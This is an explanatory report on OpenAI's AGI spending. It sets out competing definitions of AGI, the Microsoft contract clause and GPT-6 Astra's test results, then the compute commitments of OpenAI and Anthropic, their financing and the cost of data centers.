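# OpenAI's spending on AGI: whether products can pay for it, and whether language models lead to general intelligence

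## What OpenAI means by AGI, and the two questions in dispute

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI roughly means software that can do most of the mental work people do. OpenAI and its rivals have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for chips, buildings and electricity, and people who argue about that spending often conflate two questions. The commercial question is whether these companies can earn enough from products such as chatbots and coding assistants to cover the spending. The scientific question is whether language models, the kind of AI inside those products, can become generally intelligent. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other. Both answers depend on what "language model" and "AGI" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

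### How a language model works, and why it costs money

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers cut a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the network a stretch of them. The network returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program shifts the parameters slightly to lower the error, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Grammar and facts help to lower the error, and so does arithmetic, since the surest way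 to predict what follows "48 plus 57 equals" is to add. To write, the network picks a likely token, appends it to the text and predicts again.

Pre-training produces a network that continues text plausibly but not necessarily correctly, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more probable. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and to turn back when a step fails. OpenAI released its first such "reasoning" models in 2024. In an interview at a Goldman Sachs conference in March 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, compared this process to solving a crossword, in which the solver fills in one across, finds that it clashes with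 one down, and crosses it out.

Developers connect the model to ordinary software called a harness. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it in a browser or a code editor and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Repeating this loop lets the model carry out a task in many steps, which makes it an agent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and says it can lay out a printed circuit board or draft a tax return by operating the usual programs directly (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

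A company pays for training before it has anything to sell. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic, at its Stargate site in Texas. Inference, which means running the finished model, costs money every time somebody uses it, because each new token takes another pass through the network. With most older software, an extra user costs next to nothing. Reasoning models and agents cost more to run because they produce many tokens that the user never reads. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize put the cost of running Astra through one set of puzzle games at between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings.

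Research and products also compete for the same chips. Friar said that OpenAI had its video generator Sora ready in about February or March 2024 but held it back until nearly December because it lacked computing power. She said her worst daily decision was refusing researchers the compute they asked for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects inference to fund training. In a July 2026 podcast interview, summarized in Chinese in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he argued that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for it.

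### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd interprets this as the point at which one would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, and he judged in spring 2026 that the models of the time clearly fell short. The Charter's wording does not exclude physical work, so on a strict reading nursing and bricklaying count too. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, argued in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Changes in these can therefore move the threshold without any change in the technology.

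OpenAI has defined AGI in different ways. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without specifying which humans or what the systems must be smarter at. Friar's 2025 definition required only that AI be able to take on a majority of valuable human work, not that it do the work better than humans.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, contained a second definition of AGI, based on profit. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported the definition in December 2024, and the programmer Willison (2026) discusses it alongside OpenAI's public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI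 Microsoft AGI clause*. Accountants can work with a profit figure, which they could not do with the Charter's definition, but profit does not measure general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects the profit definition using the example of the iPhone, a narrow technology that earns billions without being generally intelligent. A fully general system would also fail the test if its maker had to sell it at cost.

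Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grades instead of a single threshold in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023). They rated systems separately on generality (the range of tasks a system can do) and performance (how well it does them). "Emerging" performance is equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person's. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, counts as virtuoso but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but only emerging. The scheme covers mental tasks, including planning and learning new skills, but not physical ones. It grades what a system could do, so slow adoption by employers would not lower its grade. When other researchers say AGI without qualification,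 they often mean the competent level. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses the term that way and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues built a test instead. They say an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their test covers ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 points out of 10 for reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new experience. The project page still showed only those two models in August 2026, so the much stronger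 systems of this autumn have no official score.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that when the points are added up, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory and be, in effect, an amnesiac. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a reply to their paper, argues that general intelligence requires adequacy in every area, so strength in one cannot make up for a severe deficit in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores instead of adding them, would put GPT-5 at zero.

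### The Microsoft clause

For several years the definition of AGI had a legal consequence. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to raise money for computing power. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The Charter offered no way to settle such a dispute, but the $100 billion figure did.

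In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until verification, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. As late as 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for declaring it remained the same.

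OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement again two months later. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, published on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) said that its revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and the news site The Verge read the terms the same way.

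### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but nothing in the published contract terms depended on whether he was right. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman has used nearly the same phrase.

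Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman three days later: "AGI has arrived." The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims for language models and a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The research firm Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, agreed with Huang's conclusion but thought his claim was closer to marketing than measurement. It also accused the critics of shifting the standard for AGI toward superintelligence.

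ARC Prize, a foundation that compares AI systems with people, had the most detailed evidence. Its test ARC-AGI-3 puts a player in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the goal. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline. Astra solved nearly everything in its best configurations, and at the maximum setting it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Yet ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as a system that can acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", but these games have fixed rules and clear endings, which much of life lacks.

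People who agree on what Astra can do could still disagree on whether it is AGI, largely because the Charter's definition uses the word "most" and ARC Prize's uses "any". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he strongly expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If he is right, and few people earn a living from those things, Astra could still qualify under the Charter by outperforming people at most paid work. Under ARC Prize's definition, a single such skill would disqualify Astra if it could not learn the skill as efficiently as the child.

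### What counts as a language model

The other term is also ambiguous, as the Astra results show. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories. At maximum effort Astra scored 62.7% in the first and 98.6% in the second, and at low effort it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The trained network was the same in every run. The scores from the standard harness could be cited to support the claim that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game, and the scores from the other to dispute it.

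Hendrycks and colleagues describe such aids as very long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the lack of a real long-term memory and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works. Whether the result would still be a language model is partly a matter of taste. It would matter little to Morris and colleagues, since one of their principles is to judge capabilities and ignore the process behind them. Todd argues that even if the raw intelligence already exists and lacks only the right scaffolding, as some people say, there is no AGI until somebody builds that scaffolding.

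The dispute over spending needs a broad definition of "language model", because companies buy compute for whole systems. Here the term covers any system built around a network that developers first trained to predict text, whatever training, memory and tools they added later. This breadth makes "language models will lead to AGI" easier to defend, since almost any future invention could count as one more addition. A sceptic who says that predicting text will never suffice may be right about pre-training and still lose the argument about the systems that OpenAI sells. The claim about AGI becomes testable when the sceptic names the missing ability, such as lasting memory, and the optimist says which additions are allowed.

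### Two questions, four combinations

Once the terms are defined, the two questions can be answered separately. Products can pay for the spending if revenue from systems short of AGI covers OpenAI's commitments as they fall due. Language models lead to AGI if systems built around them meet a definition that the person making the claim has named. The profit definition in the Microsoft contract made the questions impossible to separate, because enough commercial success would have counted as AGI.

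| | Language models lead to AGI | Language models do not lead to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Products can pay** | Sales carry the spending until AGI arrives | AI becomes a large, profitable industry of narrower tools |
| **Products cannot pay** | AGI is reachable, but only for those who can fund losses until then | Companies cancel or renegotiate commitments, and investors take the losses |

OpenAI's own position is at the top left. At the top right, OpenAI would fall short of its mission but might still satisfy its lenders. At the bottom left, a company could be right about the technology but run out of money before reaching AGI, or it could reach AGI but have competitors who sell the same ability too cheaply for anyone to recover the cost.

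The two answers affect each other, since better models attract more customers and revenue buys the compute for further research. But evidence for one answer is not evidence for the other. Strong sales of coding assistants show that programmers find them worth the price, but not whether the same models could learn to manage a hospital. A company can also be right that language models lead to AGI and still default before reaching it, because suppliers must be paid on fixed dates and no one knows when AGI will arrive.

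## What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend, and who finances it

OpenAI is private and does not publish accounts that show what it owes its suppliers or when payment is due. Outsiders work this out from remarks by its executives, presentations that reach the press, and the filings of companies that sell to it. Between November 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI gave totals of $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and $856 billion. Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts and how many years it covers.

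### OpenAI's changing total

The $1.4 trillion figure began as the estimated cost of a plan Altman described in a livestream in late October 2025, to develop 30 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, 2025). Labs measure data centers by the electricity they draw. A few days later, the investor Brad Gerstner asked him on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to spending that much. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied (Ma, 2025). On 6 November he gave a time frame, writing that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (quoted in Bort, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion*, 2025).

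By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to an anonymous source in Fortune (2026), which looked like a cut of more than half. But in a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal, OpenAI projected about $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to the end of 2030, the Financial Times reported in September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculated that this was roughly 43% above the February number.

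| Date of figure | Total | OpenAI's description | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Commitments | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Planned spending on compute | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Projected spending on computing power and infrastructure | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

Each average is the total divided by the number of years, assuming the February plan covers five. Actual spending will probably start lower and end higher. Spread evenly over eight years, Altman's $1.4 trillion would come to $875 billion in five years, which is close to the July projection. If he expected spending to rise over time, the July projection is faster than his original plan. The comparison is rough because the $1.4 trillion was an estimate of what the capacity would cost to build, and OpenAI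 rents much of its capacity from companies that pay to build it.

If both figures run to the end of 2030, the rise from $600 billion to $856 billion is not due to a change in the period covered. Stan cautions that the July category, which includes infrastructure, may be broader than February's. But that probably doesn't explain all of the growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in September that OpenAI had raised its forecast for compute through 2030 to roughly $750 billion, from $665 billion earlier in the year.

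People also use "forecast" and "commitment" loosely when they describe the $665 billion. Parekh calls it a spending forecast, while *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report in The Information that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments. OpenAI can lower a forecast at any time, but it may need a supplier's consent to get out of a commitment. The contracts are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI must pay than any of the totals.

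### OpenAI's contracts

By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had signed contracts for computing power worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That is about half the sum that Altman called commitments a year earlier. AIStockWire counts contracts at face value and "up to" deals at their maximum, so actual spending could be lower.

Oracle, a database company that has expanded into cloud computing, has the largest contract. Microsoft's contract dates from the October 2025 restructuring of its partnership with OpenAI. Among the smaller suppliers, CoreWeave rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips, and Cerebras makes its own AI chips.

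| Supplier | Value of OpenAI's contracts | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | Partly cancelable |

The Amazon figure is OpenAI's total minus the other contracts. It also matches Amazon's $248 billion of contracts with the two labs minus Anthropic's $110 billion minimum.

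OpenAI's purchases from Oracle are due to start in 2027 and run for five years, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). Spread evenly, they would come to $60 billion a year. OpenAI's entire annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

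Outsiders can't tell how firm most of these commitments are. The supplier filings and company announcements that AIStockWire used give no cancellation terms for $688 billion of the $730.4 billion. AIStockWire notes that this doesn't mean the contracts can be canceled. But anyone buying Oracle's shares or bonds has to guess at the terms of a contract on which much of Oracle's construction depends.

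### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, has disclosed far more. To sell shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a prospectus with US regulators, which it amended several times. In the 10 November version, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Parekh reports that Anthropic had told investors about a year earlier that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029.

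Anthropic's new total is larger than OpenAI's $856 billion, but it covers a much longer period. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. OpenAI's figure runs only to 2030 and is a projection, so it can include capacity OpenAI has not yet signed for. Anthropic's figure includes only agreements it has already made, and the company will presumably make more.

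The $900.9 billion also includes leases that had not started, on which AIStockWire estimates future payments of $451.2 billion. (This is close to the amount due before 2031 only by coincidence.) Anthropic can terminate some of the leases, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord obtaining permits or a loan. AIStockWire excludes data center leases from its own count because a company that leases a building often resells the capacity as cloud computing, so the same money could be counted twice. By that count, Anthropic has signed for $671.5 billion, slightly less than OpenAI.

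The two companies differ more in how much of this spending they could escape. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The non-cancelable group includes minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers hand capacity over, so construction delays also delay payment. Anthropic can also end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft does not deliver.

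Other Anthropic deals are much less binding. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in all. Parekh notes that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Adding the full $45 billion to the Google minimum, a firm debt of more than $100 billion, therefore overstates what Anthropic is obliged to pay.

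Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. In June 2026 their contracts guaranteed Anthropic only about $10.8 billion of future business. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it cannot pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. How well this protects Anthropic depends on whether it has estimated the 10th percentile correctly, and a business growing this fast has little history on which to base the estimate.

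### OpenAI's fundraising in 2026

OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it needs continued investment to pay its suppliers. In *Scaling AI for everyone*, published on 27 February 2026, it announced $110 billion of new investment. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised $30 billion each. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion with it. Amazon was to invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion in the following months only if certain conditions were met, according to Capacity's *OpenAI secures $110bn funding round led by Amazon, Nvidia & Softbank* (2026). By March other investors, including Microsoft, had brought the round to $122 billion.

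In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in its autumn funding round, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It later lowered its target to at most $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors until 30 October to commit, and that some used the time to reduce their allocations. Investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round with Coatue, an American investment firm. Deutscher reported that the first $11 billion reached OpenAI on 6 November.

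The remaining $9 billion has been harder to raise. On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to commit (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) reports that investors worry most about the valuation and next about OpenAI's ability to raise cash.

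Some of the trouble had little to do with OpenAI. AI stocks fell sharply on the day of the October deadline. Anthropic's shares went on sale in November, giving investors another way to bet on the industry. The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below early expectations of $2 trillion. OpenAI was also asking for a valuation nearly 50% above the one it had reached in March, which even investors who believed in its business could consider too high.

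In July, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash by the end of 2030. The two funding rounds of 2026 would bring in $142 billion, about half of that, if every investor paid in full. OpenAI had been counting on a stock market listing to raise money from a much wider group of investors, but it has put the listing off until the first half of 2027, according to the Financial Times. The delay also postpones the prospectus, in which OpenAI would probably have to describe its contracts as fully as Anthropic has described its own.

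### How a supplier's investment returns as sales

Amazon and Nvidia both invest in OpenAI and profit from what it buys, an arrangement critics call circular financing. OpenAI secured infrastructure deals with both companies along with their investments, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*.

Amazon pays OpenAI cash for shares. OpenAI uses cash to rent computing power from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, and Amazon records the rent as revenue. Money also moves in both directions between Nvidia and OpenAI, but with an extra step, because OpenAI gets most of its Nvidia chips through cloud companies. Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle or CoreWeave for computing capacity, and those companies buy the chips from Nvidia.

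As a simplified example, suppose a cloud company invests $10 million in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the company's services, and those services cost $6 million to provide. The cloud company reports $10 million of revenue and $4 million of profit. But the revenue only returned the money it had invested, and it spent $6 million on electricity, staff and equipment, so it now has $6 million less cash, plus shares in the lab. The profit was real if the shares are worth $10 million, but if they turn out to be worthless, the company has given away computing that cost it $6 million, despite reporting a profit.

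The sales are real, since Nvidia delivers the chips and people use them. But the suppliers investing in OpenAI can fund only part of its spending. Amazon's $50 billion, if paid in full, would cover a little over a third of OpenAI's contracts with Amazon. *NVIDIA and OpenAI Announce 'the Biggest AI Infrastructure Project in History'* describes an earlier plan, announced in September 2025, for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That comes to at most $10 billion per gigawatt, while Parekh estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion or more, so at least four-fifths of the money would have had to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

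The arrangement is risky partly because Nvidia's rising sales can mislead investors about demand for AI, since Nvidia's own money paid for some of that demand. If OpenAI gets into difficulty, Nvidia also loses sales just as its OpenAI shares lose value. Nvidia has promised to support other companies in the AI supply chain if they run short of money, which has led to worries about a "Bank of Nvidia" (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*).

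### How partners borrow to build

OpenAI projects $856 billion of spending but only $278 billion of cash burn, partly because it expects its revenue to grow about tenfold by 2030. Another reason, according to Stan, is that partners finance much of the construction. They borrow now and expect OpenAI's payments to cover the debt later.

Oracle, the clearest case, has to put up buildings and fill them with chips before OpenAI's payments under the $300 billion contract begin. In early November 2026 it sold $10 billion of new shares and borrowed another $10 billion at interest rates between 7% and 8.5%, or $700 million to $850 million a year. ServerNews reports that these deals, together with a $20 billion share sale finished earlier in Oracle's financial year, completed a plan to raise $40 billion. Selling shares spreads the risk among Oracle's owners, but Oracle owes interest on its bonds whatever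 OpenAI does.

Companies can also keep such borrowing off their own balance sheets. A cloud company and some investors set up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, to own a data center. The vehicle borrows most of the construction cost, so the loan is its debt rather than the cloud company's. The cloud company signs a lease that can commit it to paying rent for many years. Lenders accept the arrangement because the rent will repay them, and sometimes also because the cloud company guarantees part of the loan.

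In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected outside investors and lenders to provide about half of the money, mostly as debt. In *Building AI on credit*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Eren (2026) found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements now finance a rising share of AI infrastructure construction.

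### Who loses if OpenAI pays less than planned

OpenAI could pay less without breaking a promise by lowering a forecast or by using less than the maximum in an "up to" contract. It could also ask a supplier for more time. The problem would be serious if Oracle or another company had already borrowed money and built capacity that OpenAI could not or did not pay for.

OpenAI's shareholders would probably lose first, since the $1.25 trillion valuation assumes years of rapid growth. They include Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, which would also lose sales. Amazon and Microsoft could absorb large losses because their other businesses produce a lot of cash. Oracle could absorb less. It would own data centers without a paying tenant and still owe interest on the money it borrowed to build them. Its shareholders would bear the loss until the company could no longer pay its debts, and then its bondholders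 would lose money too.

Investors already demand higher returns from the weaker companies because of this risk. Faisal reports that CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 were recently trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, with a yield of around 18%. CoreWeave has not defaulted, and the price also reflects doubts about the company itself, but lenders in general have become more careful. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly been trying to sell portfolios of AI-related loans, and some private credit funds (which lend directly to companies) have become choosier about data centers.

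Losses inside a special purpose vehicle are harder to trace. If the tenant stops paying rent, the vehicle cannot repay its lenders, and they turn to whoever guaranteed the loan. A cloud company that seemed to have moved the debt elsewhere might then have to repay it. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) also describes how one company may be a project's investor, customer and supplier. This overlap can hide who would finally bear the loss.

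In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was now more likely to spread to others. It expected the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It put the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) quotes the Bank's view that these commitments "could come under strain" if investors began to expect less revenue from AI.

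The $4 trillion covers everything that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX owe or have promised, including leases and guarantees. Most of it would remain payable if OpenAI disappeared. It measures what these companies might have to pay, and the Bank does not predict that anyone will lose that much.

The Bank is concerned that losses would reach people who never invested in AI. Investors who lose heavily on technology shares may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay what they borrowed, and that would raise borrowing costs for governments. A milder shock came in November, when companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week and later recovered part of it. The Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited and that the UK financial system had coped. But these were falls in share prices, and no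 large buyer of computing power had missed a payment, so there was still little evidence of how the loans and guarantees would hold up.

### The suppliers' reply

The suppliers answer that they have more customers than capacity. Oracle said in November that it had all the money it needed for its current round of construction and that reports to the contrary were wrong. Its backlog of signed orders had grown by $26 billion in a quarter. It also said that in the "overwhelming majority" of contracts, customers pay in advance, bring their own chips or make similar arrangements, so it does not need to raise more capital to serve them. These terms move much of the risk from Oracle to its customers.

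OpenAI likewise justified its February fundraising by saying that it needed more compute to serve surging demand. Parekh expects computing power to stay scarce until at least the end of the decade. Anthropic's purchases support his view, since it now rents capacity from SpaceX, which competes with it in AI, and from Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest large backer. If computing power is that scarce, Oracle could find another tenant for any space OpenAI gave up.

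A long order book is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of contracts that AIStockWire has counted. Their orders show how much computing power they expect to need, which may differ from how much their customers will pay for. According to Landymore, OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed between the end of September and the end of November, which insiders attributed to customers not increasing their spending.

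Oracle's chances of finding another tenant therefore depend on why OpenAI fell short. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing power and might well take over the space. If businesses in general decided that AI was worth less than they had thought, Anthropic would also be trying to shed capacity, and Oracle would still owe its bondholders.

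## The electricity, chips and buildings the commitments require

OpenAI's suppliers cannot deliver what they have sold until they have buildings full of chips and enough power to run them. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each building at OpenAI's main site in Texas has about 103 megawatts of servers, or about a tenth of a gigawatt. Each building holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips, so a full gigawatt of servers would take nearly ten such buildings and some 485,000 chips.

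A site typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its servers, because cooling and lighting need power too. At Abilene the ratio is closer to 1.5, with 824 megawatts of servers on a 1.2-gigawatt site. Companies often announce a number of gigawatts without saying whether they mean the servers or the whole site, which explains some of the disagreement about cost.

### What one gigawatt costs

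Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that a frontier data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for chips and other computing hardware, and $14 billion is for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power, because some of the site's power doesn't reach the servers.

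The brokerage Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). It priced one rack of Nvidia's chips at $5.9 million, including $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. Nvidia's own figure was $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thought was based on later generations of chips. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses $50 billion.

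| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What the gigawatt measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | About $30 billion | Whole site |
| Bernstein, late 2025 | $35 billion | Not specified |
| Epoch AI, Abilene, November 2026 | $38 billion | Servers |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | Servers |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, August 2026 | $50 billion | Not specified |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | Not specified |

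Altman's $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts comes to about $47 billion per gigawatt, well within this range.

A developer that builds its own power plant pays roughly $8–10 billion more per gigawatt, based on two figures. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, puts a "powered shell" (a finished building without chips) at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, which built Abilene, said his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt with the gas plants included.

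Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year. Its model spreads the purchase price over the life of the equipment and adds a return for investors, which comes to 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and 13 cents for each dollar spent on the building. The annual total is $7 billion if the computing hardware lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. Renting costs more than owning. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume a rent of about $12 billion per gigawatt a year, and estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion.

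Electricity is a small part of this cost, at about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, on Epoch AI's assumptions. Those are a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71% of capacity and 14% extra energy for cooling and other overheads. Paying twice the usual price for electricity would therefore add only 7% to a developer's costs. Chips that stand idle for lack of power still have to be paid for, so getting power a year earlier can be worth far more to an AI company than getting it at a lower price.

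### Thirty gigawatts in terawatt-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would use about 263 terawatt-hours a year at full load, or about 187 at Epoch AI's figure of 71% of full load.

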